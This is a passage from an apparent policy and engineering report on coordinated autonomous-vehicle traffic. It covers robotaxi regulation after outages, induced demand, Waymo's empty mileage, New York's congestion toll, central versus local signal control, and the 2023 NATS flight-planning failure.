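In 2024, before the blackout, California passed a law on some of these problems and gave companies until 1 July 2026 to comply. The DMV approved detailed rules on 28 April 2026. They let police cite a company for moving violations by its cars (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Companies must also respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary exclusion zone, which the cars must leave or stay out of. A company whose cars violate the zone risks having its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News.

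The power to declare zones is a real change because Waymo declined at the March hearing to commit to linking its software with the city's "avoid the area" notices. The limit on response times matters too. If Waymo had answered all 31 calls on the night of the blackout within 30 seconds, dispatchers would have waited at most about 16 minutes in total.

Neither rule deals with the backlog. A fire department official told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so a prompt answer does not guarantee that the car will move. When they cannot, firefighters may have to drive it out of the way. A car that is waiting for permission to cross a junction also cannot leave an exclusion zone.

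San Francisco has asked the state to go further and require each company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet and to test that plan in exercises with the city. The city also wants data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo has treated this data as confidential, except for the figures it released about the blackout. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking.

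The state's two regulators have since treated Waymo differently. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle. The DMV imposed its freeway ban three months later. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not set a date for a decision.

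China's government first responded to the Wuhan stoppage by suspending new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide a few weeks later. The suspension prevented every operator from enlarging its fleet, starting new tests or entering new cities. Permits became available again in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

A proposed national standard deals with the dependency more directly. On 16 June, its drafters completed the version for final approval. It would require a car's own system to choose and carry out a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A fleet that met this requirement should be able to handle a lost connection like the one reported in Wuhan. The standard might also prevent a backlog like San Francisco's, depending on how long a car may wait for an answer before the assistance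 counts as having failed.

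## Does smoother traffic attract more traffic?

In the simulations of reservation junctions and platoons, the modeller sets how many cars arrive, regardless of how long the trip takes. Real travellers respond to the time and cost of a trip. If coordination makes a road faster, more people will use it, and this induced travel could fill the spare capacity that makes a coordination failure tolerable.

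### Where the extra traffic comes from

When traffic flows more smoothly, some drivers who left home at 6 a.m. to avoid the rush go back to leaving at 8 within days, and other people switch from parallel roads or the train. More gradually, people make trips they used to skip, drive to more distant shops or accept jobs further away. Over years, households move further out and firms put warehouses near the motorway. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1962 that wider motorways do not eliminate rush-hour congestion, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?*

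These responses affect traffic counts differently. The driver who now leaves at 8 adds to the rush-hour queue but not to the day's mileage. The driver who switched from the parallel road frees some space on that road. A count on one widened road therefore overstates the new travel, while a city's total daily mileage may not show that the rush-hour queue has returned.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, describe the process as a balance. People drive when a trip is worth more to them than the time and money it takes, and both increase as the road fills. New lanes reduce both at any given level of traffic, so traffic grows until the trip is only just worthwhile for the last driver. The increase is larger when more people were already close to making the trip.

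### What American motorway data show

Duranton and Turner measured the increase for interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their basic equation is

ln(vehicle-kilometres) = constant + ρ × ln(lane-kilometres) + effects of other city characteristics.

The elasticity ρ is the percentage by which driving rises when total lane length rises by 1 per cent. If ρ is zero, new lanes attract no traffic and every lane becomes emptier. If ρ is 1, traffic grows as fast as the road network, and each lane ends up as busy as before.

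A comparison between cities gave 0.86, after allowing for population and geography. This estimate could be too high or too low, because traffic also influences where governments build roads. The comparison exaggerates the effect of roads if governments build in growing cities, but understates it if they build to help declining ones. Comparing changes within each city over ten years gave 1.00.

Duranton and Turner's preferred method uses only the differences in road length that three old maps predict: a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Many motorways follow these routes, but a surveyor in 1840 could not have known how much people would drive in 1993. This method gave an elasticity of 1.03, meaning that 10 per cent more lanes lead to 10.3 per cent more driving on them.

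They also estimated where the added traffic came from:

| Source | Share of the added traffic |
|---|---|
| More driving by residents | 9 to 39% |
| More trucks and other commercial traffic | 19 to 29% |
| People moving to the area | 5 to 21% |
| Drivers switching from other major roads | 0 to 10% |

The upper figures add up to almost all of the increase and the lower ones to only a third, so the breakdown is much less certain than the total. Still, drivers switching from other roads seem to account for little of it. Extra bus services had no clear effect on motorway traffic, which fits the same explanation, because other drivers use the space left by those who take the bus.

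### How firm is the estimate?

Earlier area-wide studies, often of a single state, mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Later ones have tended to be closer to Duranton and Turner's figure. Kent Hymel's 2019 study of American urban areas found about 0.9 to 1.1, and a 2014 study of Japanese expressways by Wen-Tai Hsu and Hongliang Zhang found about 1.2 to 1.3.

The main doubt about causation is that the routes on the old maps may still affect driving in ways unrelated to motorways. A railway built in 1898, for example, may have shaped the city around it. Duranton and Turner tried to remove such effects by allowing for geography and population, and in some versions for population as far back as 1920. Their estimate is 1.10 using the motorway plan alone, 1.03 using the railways alone and 0.75 using the expeditions alone. The combined estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2 either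 way. Traffic clearly grows a lot when roads do, but the data cannot show that the two grow in exact proportion.

New roads explain only a small part of the growth in traffic between 1983 and 2003. Interstate driving in the average area rose by 105 per cent, while lane length rose by 12 per cent. With an elasticity of about 1, the new lanes account for roughly an eighth of the growth. A coordinated road could therefore fill up even if coordination induced no extra travel.

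The within-city estimate compares traffic ten years apart, so it does not show how busy a road is a year after it opens. Some responses to new roads are slow. For example, Duranton and Turner cite their own earlier finding that 10 per cent more roads raise a city's population by 1.3 per cent over ten years and 2 per cent over twenty. The operator of a new coordination system might see several years of light traffic and mistake it for permanent spare capacity.

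Critics of the "induced demand" argument also point out that the extra trips have value. If a road carries 50% more people at the same speed, congestion is no better, but more people reach jobs, shops and friends. How much they gain depends on how sensitive demand is to cost. In their 2009 working paper, Duranton and Turner estimated that it is very sensitive. If so, people would give up many of the new trips if driving became slightly more expensive, and each of those trips is worth only a little more to the traveller than it costs.

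None of these studies measured automated traffic. Shorter headways add capacity without connecting new places, so they may attract less travel than a new motorway. But automation also changes demand directly, because a passenger can work or sleep, which makes a long trip less of a burden, and the car can travel empty.

### Households with a chauffeur

Mustapha Harb and colleagues in California imitated a privately owned self-driving car by hiring chauffeurs. Their first experiment, published in 2018, tracked 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area for a week before they had a chauffeur, a week with one and a week after. The chauffeur could also run errands without the owner. The distance driven rose by 83 per cent, according to *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars* (Brasuell, 2019), though a group of 13 is too small for the exact figure to be reliable. People took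 more evening trips and longer ones.

A larger experiment covered 43 households in the Sacramento region. According to *Glimpse of the Future*, a paper about its design, the researchers recruited from a 2018 regional travel survey and chose households with a range of weekly mileages, locations and travel habits. Each household had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, 34 of them for one week and nine for two.

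*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the number of trips rose by 25 per cent, and that the chauffeur was alone in 85 per cent of the added trips. Mileage rose by 60 per cent, and more than half of the increase came from those chauffeur-only trips.

Households whose members had difficulty getting around had some of the largest increases in mileage. The added travel probably benefited them, since it may have included trips they could not make before.

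The experiment could have overstated the long-term change, because households may have saved up errands for the chauffeur's visit and the novelty had little time to wear off. It could also have understated the change, because a self-driving car would be available for all 168 hours of the week and some people may have felt awkward about sending a stranger on trivial errands. A week was too short for anyone to respond by moving house or selling a second car.

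Forty-three households are also too few for their extra driving to slow traffic. If a whole city drove 60 per cent more, queues would lengthen and people would drop some of the trips. The result is therefore better evidence of how much people would want to drive if traffic kept moving at its present speed than of how much traffic there would be.

### Cars with nobody in them

Parking charges give owners a reason to send cars away empty. Suppose a commuter lives 10 miles from an office where parking costs $20 a day, and the car costs 30 cents a mile to run. Sending the car home in the morning and calling it back in the evening saves $14 a day, because the extra 20 miles cost only $6, but it doubles the car's daily mileage.

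In 2015, Levin and Boyles added the option of sending automated cars back empty to a planning model of downtown Austin. In the model, many commuters left public transport, and the number of car trips rose sharply because each commute could include an empty return. Average speeds fell only modestly because the model also assumed that automated cars would use the road more efficiently.

Ride-hailing offers evidence from real streets, because its drivers also travel without passengers between customers. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) estimates the effect of Uber and Lyft on San Francisco traffic, using data collected from the two companies' apps and measured travel times. Weekday vehicle hours of delay rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, compared with 22 per cent in a model of 2016 without ride-hailing. On that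 estimate, ride-hailing made delay in 2016 about a third higher than it would have been.

Daniel Vignon of New York University is more sceptical. He says ride-hailing is not a major contributor to congestion and that most cities' traffic slowed by 2 to 8 per cent after it arrived, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic*. Part of the disagreement may come from whether congestion is measured by speed or by delay. Suppose a trip takes 12 minutes on an empty road and 15 in normal traffic, a delay of 3 minutes. If speed falls by 8 per cent, the trip takes 16.3 minutes and the delay grows by 43 per cent.

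Robotaxi mileage is easier to count. Using the monthly figures that Waymo must report to California's regulator, Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that its cars drove 86 million miles in the state from August 2023 to December 2025, 53.6 per cent of them with a passenger. The cars drove the rest while waiting for a request or heading to a pick-up.

The share with a passenger was 36 per cent in the first month. It rose, then levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Over the whole period, empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to about 2.8, partly because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car near each customer.

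Trips carried 1.4 passengers on average. If larger groups travel about as far as people on their own, the average number of people in a Waymo car is

0.536 × 1.4 = 0.75,

which is fewer than in a private car with only its driver. A robotaxi that replaces such a car therefore adds to traffic, though it also saves a parking space.

The comparison with human ride-hailing is less clear. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 per cent of conventional ride-hailing mileage is empty, which is close to Waymo's share. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found a wider gap. Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026) gives its figures as 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile for Waymo in California and 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York. If Waymo's cars took over the New York trips at that rate, total mileage would rise by

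1.71 / 1.49 − 1 = 15 per cent.

That compares two different places, and New York's density may help any operator find the next passenger nearby. Waymo replied that the share of miles its cars drive empty is falling, and that they make up a small fraction of ride-hailing traffic where it operates. Both points are reasonable for now. But if every car trip moved to robotaxis that ran empty for 44 per cent of their mileage, 100 miles with passengers would require 179 miles of driving. Traffic would grow by 79 per cent even if nobody made a new trip, although some of the empty miles would fall outside the rush hour or in the less busy direction.

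### How growth uses up the fallback

Suppose a lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour without coordination and demand is 1,710, or 95 per cent of capacity. Coordination raises capacity by 50 per cent to 2,700, so the same demand uses 63 per cent of it. If coordination fails while demand is still 1,710, capacity drops back to 1,800, which is still enough for all the traffic, and delays return to their level before the system existed.

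If demand then grows by 50 per cent, to 2,565 vehicles an hour, the lane is 95 per cent full again. Drivers see the same congestion as before, but the fallback, which carries only 1,800 vehicles an hour, can no longer handle the traffic. When coordination fails, the queue grows by 765 vehicles an hour.

The result does not depend on an elasticity of exactly 1. The table shows the same lane with other elasticities, assuming that capacity gained through coordination attracts travel the way new lanes do.

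| Elasticity | Demand after growth | Share of coordinated capacity | Growth of queue if coordination fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,710 an hour | 63% | None |
| 0.3 | 1,931 an hour | 72% | 131 an hour |
| 0.7 | 2,271 an hour | 84% | 471 an hour |
| 1.0 | 2,565 an hour | 95% | 765 an hour |

The fallback becomes inadequate once demand passes 1,800, an increase of only 5 per cent. An elasticity of 0.13 is enough to cause that increase. At 0.3, the road still feels much less crowded than it used to, but a failure produces a queue that keeps growing.

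Repairing the fault does not clear the queue immediately. In the earlier example of a lane with 1-second headways, an hour on the fallback leaves a queue of 1,200 vehicles. The repaired lane can carry 3,600 vehicles an hour against demand of 3,000, so the queue shrinks by 600 an hour and takes two hours to clear. The 2,700-vehicle lane at 95 per cent of capacity can clear only 135 queued vehicles an hour, so its queue of 765 would take more than five and a half hours to clear if demand stayed the same. In practice, demand would usually fall after the rush hour and the queue would clear sooner.

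The platoon lane described earlier has a weak fallback. When its radios fail, its capacity drops to about 1,100 vehicles an hour, so it could not carry the original 1,710 even without any growth in traffic.

Travellers have little reason to prevent this. They choose homes, jobs and routes by their usual trip times, and a failure once a year barely changes the average. Demand therefore tends to grow towards what the road can carry on a normal day, and drivers do not see how little the fallback can carry until they need it.

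### What New York's toll achieved

A toll can keep some of the capacity free, because a driver attracted by the faster road still has to pay to use it. Since January 2025, cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during peak hours (5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays).

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare speeds in the toll zone with an estimate, based on other large American cities, of speeds without the toll. Actual speeds were 11 per cent higher than the estimate. The gain fell from 15 per cent in the first four months to 10 per cent after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the streets were faster. This looks like induced travel, but it offset only part of the improvement.

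Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on roads where at least 80 per cent of drivers were also passing through the zone. The gains were large relative to the reduction in traffic, as expected on roads close to full.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the public transport agency that receives the money, reports a smaller increase in speed for the first year. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026) reports that weekday speeds were 4 per cent higher than in 2024. It also reports 73,000 fewer vehicles entering the zone each day, a drop of 11 per cent, and 7.1 per cent less driving inside it. The two speed figures are compatible if traffic would otherwise have slowed by about 6 per cent, though they also come from different data.

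SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that vehicle entries had fallen below their first-year level, but the city's measure of taxi speeds had fallen too. The toll has clearly reduced entries, but its lasting effect on speed is less certain. In Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, a supporter whose traffic model state officials had used when drafting the law called the results "more humdrum" than expected, noting that the toll was raising less money than he had predicted.

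A toll with this effect would not restore the fallback on a road where demand has grown by half. Cutting 2,565 vehicles an hour by 11 per cent leaves 2,283, so the queue would still grow by 483 vehicles an hour during a failure. Reducing demand to the 1,800 an hour that the road can carry during a failure would take a 30 per cent cut. A city that wanted a usable fallback would therefore need a higher toll than one that only wanted faster traffic on ordinary days.

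Even the present toll faced years of opposition. Nessen (2026) reported in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* that the toll survived a federal attempt to end it, and that in November 2026 the federal government offered other large cities $100 million in grants for traffic schemes, including similar tolls.

### Empty trips, shared rides and smaller fleets

New York's toll does little to discourage empty driving. Taxis pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hailing cars $1.50, however far they drove to reach the passenger. A private car pays $9 for the whole day, so a self-driving car could circle the zone for hours to avoid a parking fee.

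An earlier surcharge shows the limits of charging only one kind of vehicle. From 2019, New York added $2.50 to $2.75 to taxi and ride-hailing trips in Manhattan below 96th Street. Vignon and Yanchao Li compared trips and speeds inside and outside that area, before and after the change. Taxi and ride-hailing trips fell by 11 per cent, but traffic speeds hardly changed. Other drivers may have taken the space, or taxis and ride-hailing cars may have spent more time driving without passengers, but the study's summary does not establish which.

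A charge on empty miles would address the second problem. Schaller Consulting proposed combining a fee per trip with a reduction in the time that taxis and ride-hailing cars spend unoccupied. It estimated that this could nearly reverse a 23 per cent decline in Manhattan traffic speeds since 2010. A report for the New York City Council also recommended giving companies incentives to reduce empty time. These benefits are estimates from models rather than results from a city that has tried such a charge.

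Such a charge would work only if the cars had somewhere to wait. Waymo's cars in California spend about 58 per cent of their empty time parked. The Hunter College report estimates that if that share fell to 25 per cent in New York, robotaxis there would drive about 62,000 more miles a day. Waymo owns its cars and pays for every empty mile, so it already has a reason to park them. It has also asked cities for more kerb space. Parking the cars would reduce traffic but take space from buses, cyclists and deliveries.

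Sharing could save more mileage, because one car would carry people who would otherwise take two. There is little sign of this so far. Waymo's average of 1.4 passengers a trip has stayed almost constant since 2023, and that figure includes families and friends who would have travelled together anyway. With 44 per cent of its mileage empty, a robotaxi would need almost 1.8 passengers a trip to carry as many people per mile as a car with only its driver.

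Limiting the number of robotaxis is simpler to enforce. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends using licences to control their growth and considering limits on where they can drive in dense areas with good public transport. In the Hunter College report, 2,000 robotaxis that replaced no existing trips would add 293,800 miles a day, or about 147 per car. A cap would also limit how many cars one software fault could stop.

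A cap on robotaxis doesn't limit total traffic, because private cars can fill the road space. China's suspension of new permits after the Wuhan stoppage stopped fleets from growing, but it lasted only a few months and was meant to improve safety, so it is a poor test of how a cap affects congestion.

To keep the fallback workable, a city would have to limit all traffic on the road, by charging for access or controlling entry. On the 2,700-vehicle lane, that means holding demand to 1,800, only 5 per cent more than before coordination. The lane would then be two-thirds full on an ordinary day, and most of the benefit would be shorter waits rather than more trips.

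## Would local control fail less badly than central control?

One argument for central control is that a city has to control entry to its roads to keep traffic within what its fallback can carry, and this requires information from more than one junction. Another is that drivers who each choose the fastest route for themselves can make the average trip slower than it needs to be.

### How much a planner could save

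The economist Arthur Pigou gave the simplest example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The time on the narrow road is proportional to the number of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour with 500 drivers and an hour with all 1,000. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and every trip takes an hour.

If a planner sends a share *x* of the drivers to the wide road, the average trip in hours is

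*x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × (1 − *x*) = 1 − *x* + *x*².

This is smallest when *x* is 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

The price of anarchy is the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes, divided by the lowest total possible. Here it is 1 / (3/4) = 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road increases linearly with its traffic. Even a perfect planner could therefore save at most a quarter of total travel time in such a network.

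Delays on real roads grow more steeply as the road fills, so better routing could save more time. If the narrow road's travel time grew with the fourth power of its traffic, the best average would be about 28 minutes, and the price of anarchy would be 2.15. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports that this ratio has no upper limit as delays grow more steeply with traffic. But it also reports an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore, so perfect routing there would save at most 10 to 18 per cent of travel time.

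The planner also has to get drivers to obey. Drivers on the wide road take twice as long as the others and could save almost half an hour by switching. A fleet operator can order its cars onto the wide road, and it has some reason to. If one company owns 300 of the 1,000 cars, it does best by sending 150 of them to the wide road. The narrow road then takes 51 minutes, and the company's trips average 55.5 minutes instead of 60. The other drivers save 9 minutes each, twice as much as the company's passengers save on average, so the company has no reason to send as many cars to the wide road as the planner would.

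### Max-pressure control

The best-developed local alternative is max-pressure control, which engineers adapted from radio networks. Each junction looks only at its own queues and those at the next junctions. It gives the green light to the movements with the highest pressure:

pressure = sum over those movements of service rate × (queue here − queue ahead).

The service rate is how many cars a minute can cross on green. The queue ahead is an average of the queues at the next junction, weighted by the share of cars that make each turn there. If 20 cars are waiting there to go straight on and 10 to turn left, and 80 per cent of cars go straight on and 20 per cent turn left, the queue ahead is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18.

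| Green light for | Queue here | Queue ahead | Service rate | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 18 | 30 a minute | 60 |
| Side road | 12 | 3 | 15 a minute | 135 |

The side road goes first, although its queue is shorter and moves more slowly, because cars from the main road would only join another long queue. If the queue ahead on the main road shrank to 4 cars, the main road's pressure would rise to 480 and the main road would get the green light.

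Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that if any controller can keep a network's queues from growing for ever, max-pressure can too, without knowing demand in advance. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the proof. It adds up the squares of all the queue lengths to get a total, *Q*², and shows that

expected change in *Q*² in one time step ≤ *k* − ε*Q*,

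where *k* and ε are positive constants. Once *Q* is larger than *k*/ε, the queues tend to shrink. Squaring explains why the rule compares queues. Moving one car from a queue of 12 to a queue of 3 cuts the sum of the two squares by 16, while moving one from a queue of 20 to a queue of 18 cuts it by only 2.

Queues can still be long under this guarantee, because ε shrinks as demand approaches capacity, which raises the limit on the queues. The proof assumes that streets have unlimited room for waiting cars, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that the turning shares are known and fixed. A 70-metre block that holds ten cars a lane breaks the first assumption. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version that allows for limited room inside the network and keeps the guarantee, but only by letting queues grow without limit at the entrances.

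Drivers who change their routes are harder to account for. *Improved Traffic Operations through Real-Time Data Collection and Control* (Boyles and Levin, 2016) shows that every rule that relies on local pressure fails in the back-street paradox described earlier, because no queue ever forms at the junction.

The basic rule can also starve a side road of green time. A lone car on the side road would create a pressure of only 15, even if the road ahead were empty, so it would wait as long as the main road's pressure stayed higher. One remedy is to set a maximum time between green lights for each movement.

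### Max-pressure in reservations and on real streets

Boyles and Levin adapted the rule to reservations by giving each car a weight based on the queue it would leave and the queue it would join. In the downtown Austin model, the adapted rule beat first come, first served. It shortened the average trip by 16 per cent at full demand but only 7 per cent at 70 per cent of full demand, so the order in which cars cross matters more as the streets fill.

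Their version is not fully local, because a real junction would need data from well beyond its neighbours. A short street can't hold enough cars to produce a high pressure, so they counted the cars in the whole connected jam, including those on earlier streets. *Blue Phase* (2018) extends the approach to mixed traffic by adding phases that only automated cars may use and choosing when to use them based on pressure.

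Field trials have been small. According to Al Asif and colleagues, a version of the rule that uses travel times instead of queues cut travel time by about 4 per cent at a junction in Jerusalem, and another version shortened queues at a T-junction in Nesher, Israel. A related controller cut delay by a maximum of 12 to 30 per cent at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, but it did not account for the queues ahead. None of these trials ran the full rule at several neighbouring junctions, the situation the guarantee covers.

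By late 2024, American researchers had not tested max-pressure control on real roads. *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), a report for MnDOT, Minnesota's transport department, describes tests of the rule on a real signal controller connected to simulated traffic. *Smoother traffic flow through better signal timing*, from CTS, a transport research centre at the University of Minnesota, presents these tests as a step towards field trials, following simulations of seven junctions that showed much shorter delays.

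### Crossing without a manager

Max-pressure still needs a controller at every junction. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a system without one for small junctions, where an intersection manager would cost too much. Each car starts broadcasting a claim 75 metres from the junction and repeats it until it has crossed. The claim gives the car's lane, its turn, and its entry and exit times. If two moving cars' claims conflict, the car that will leave first has priority. A car stopped at the line has priority over every moving car, and between two stopped cars, the one on the right goes first.

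The simulation used a junction with one lane in each direction. Below 0.3 vehicles a second, most cars under the new scheme crossed without slowing down for others, while a four-way stop delayed each car by about 3 seconds and a traffic light by about 18. The four-way stop reached its limit at 0.35 vehicles a second. The new scheme handled about 0.7, or 630 an hour in each incoming lane, before traffic backed up. Dresner and Stone's managed prototype, also with one lane in each direction, handled about one vehicle a second with almost no delay, though none of its cars turned.

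The scheme's priority rule limits its capacity. In heavy traffic, a car is almost always waiting at the line, and it has priority over moving cars. Moving cars must therefore stop before they can make a successful claim, so the junction works much like a four-way stop, except that cars whose paths don't cross can go together.

Lost messages also have a different effect without a manager, because a car enters the junction when it hears no rival claims, whereas a car that gets no answer from a manager stays out. Cars repeat their claims, so an occasional lost message should do no harm. However, other cars would not plan for a car with a dead transmitter and could detect it only with their own sensors. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues left tests of communication failures to later work, though the knowledge-based protocols described earlier can handle some of these failures.

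A car could also gain by falsely reporting that it has stopped. The protocol does nothing to discourage this, and VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest random checks with penalties. Every message carries a signature, so an inspector could at least identify the car that sent a false report.

In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues offer stronger guarantees for cars that follow a common set of local rules. They prove that the cars stay safe in all traffic, but that every car makes progress only when traffic is sparse.

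### Dividing the work between layers

A layered design leaves most decisions to the junctions and gives the centre only those that need information from a wider area. The best-studied version adds perimeter control, which limits how many cars may enter a district. Traffic flow in a district peaks at a certain number of cars. Beyond that number, queues block junctions and flow falls, eventually to gridlock. Max-pressure control alone can keep sending cars into a district that is already too full.

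In one common form, the upper layer changes the permitted inflow at regular intervals:

change in inflow = −*a* × (cars now − cars before) − *b* × (cars now − target).

Suppose the target is 3,000 cars and the number inside the district has just risen from 3,200 to 3,300. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, the controller cuts the inflow by 200 + 150 = 350 cars an hour. The lights at the edge of the district enforce the limit, and max-pressure runs the lights inside. The excess cars wait outside, so some of the queue moves to other streets.

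The upper layer can be very simple. In Al Asif and colleagues' version, the junctions at the edge of the district need only one extra figure, the density of traffic inside it. When the density passes a threshold, these junctions lower the pressure of movements into the district. This version keeps max-pressure's guarantee, within the same idealized model. Another practical advantage, according to *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022), is that a city can add a max-pressure junction without readjusting the others.

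A central planner might also improve local control without taking part in daily operation, by choosing where to install it before the system starts. In a simulated network of 33 junctions, installing max-pressure control at all of them cut total travel time by 8.2 per cent. A computer search for the best places to install it found a set of eight junctions that gave a 10.4 per cent cut and a set of 20 that gave 11.4 per cent. The junctions were chosen by testing them in the same simulation, so the advantage might be smaller on real streets.

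Mahbub, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles*, describe a system in which a coordinator keeps the queue and passes on information, while each car calculates its own speed. They tested it with one real Audi among simulated cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. Each car calculates its entry time from that of the car before it, so an error in one car's data could affect every car behind it. The design assumes that no message is late or lost.

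### Comparing the designs

No test appears to have compared central, local and layered control under the same faults, so the entries on faults, false data and recovery in this table are inferred from how the designs work.

| | Central | Local | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Can plan routes, green waves and entry limits together | Responds well to nearby queues but misses problems with route choice | Adds entry limits to local control |
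| Spread of faults | One failed server can affect every junction | One failed controller blocks its junction, and queues may then spread | Losing the centre removes the entry limits but leaves the junctions working |
| False data | One false report can change the plan for many junctions | One false report misleads a junction and perhaps its neighbours | A false count can close or overfill a district |
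| Recovery | The centre has to rebuild its plan | Each junction restarts from the queues it can measure | Junctions restart alone, and entry limits return later |

Al Asif and colleagues report the weakness in the central column as a known drawback of existing city-wide signal systems, where a failure at the centre can disrupt coordination over a large area. The city loses some efficiency if local controllers can run a reasonable timing plan on their own, but traffic stops if every car needs the centre's permission to move.

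Local control limits how far false data can spread, but it is easy to fool. In the max-pressure example, three fake cars would raise the main road's pressure from 60 to 150 and switch the green light from the side road to the main road. Because the fake cars would never leave, the main road could keep its green light while real cars waited. The attack on I-SIG, in which one car's false position jammed a junction, also worked against a controller that planned for one junction at a time.

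Layered control seems the best of the three for a city, mainly because its junctions keep working if the centre fails. It is still vulnerable when demand is high. If only the entry limits were keeping a district from gridlock, losing them could stop traffic even though every junction worked as designed.

### Local units that fail together

A local design confines a fault only if the units fail for different reasons. In the San Francisco blackout, each Waymo car decided to wait without being told to by a central computer, and the cars behaved alike because they all ran the same software. The defect that sent cars into closed freeway lanes didn't depend on central control either. A city with 500 max-pressure junctions would run a similar risk if one supplier's update caused all of them to misread their detectors.

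Buying from several suppliers would reduce this risk, but local coordination limits how much the units can differ. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' cars must all classify the same paths through a junction as conflicting, and Cai and colleagues' proof holds only if every car uses the protocol. Different teams can write the programs, but a mistake in the shared rules would affect every car. A central manager allows cars to differ more, because they only need to interpret and follow its messages.

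Local rules can also be unstable. *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) warns that junctions without central control may interact in unexpected ways, and that one earlier scheme had only informal arguments for its stability. The seven-car test showed that adaptive cruise control, in which each car relies only on its own sensors, can be unstable too.

Moving the decision into the cars also doesn't give them more time to react. A half-second gap between crossing cars is equally short whether the cars choose it or a central manager does, and widening it reduces the junction's capacity under either design.

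## Do air traffic systems and warehouse robots fail in the same ways?

Much of the evidence on coordinated road traffic comes from simulation. Air traffic control has directed thousands of aircraft a day for decades, and its worst failures lead to public inquiries. Warehouse operators also run large fleets of robots under central planning, but they publish much less about their failures, so the comparison with warehouses rests more on theory.

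### One flight plan, two identical computers

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, could no longer process flight plans automatically. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, traces the failure to a single valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named places along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds more waypoints and passes the plan on. NATS's software then extracts the UK part of the route by finding where the aircraft enters and leaves UK airspace.

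The software found the entry point correctly. It rejected two possible exit points because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did include DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place and produced a route that left the UK before entering it.

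The main computer could not resolve the contradiction, so it disconnected itself to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It protected against a broken part but not against a bug, which the panel identified as a common-mode weakness. NATS uses diverse software for radio and radar, but it told the panel that the main obstacle to wider use was the cost of developing, integrating and approving a second version.

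Restarting the computers did not help, because the system that fed them kept the plan at the front of its queue until it received confirmation that they had processed it. Each time they reconnected, they received the same plan and stopped again. NATS's engineers worked on the problem for more than four hours before they called the supplier, which took about half an hour to find the solution of moving the plan into a separate queue.

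NATS stresses that the software had handled 15 million plans without encountering this rare combination. But NATS's design document had covered duplicate waypoint names, and the supplier missed that logic when writing the code. Tests in June 2024 also showed that the original 2018 version would have set the plan aside for a person to handle and continued processing the rest. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

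The panel concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine the flight plan. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the first computer, but a weaker one for giving the same plan to the second. The supplier agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this. Checking who sent the plan would not have helped, because the plan was genuine and met the international standard.

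### Four hours of stored data

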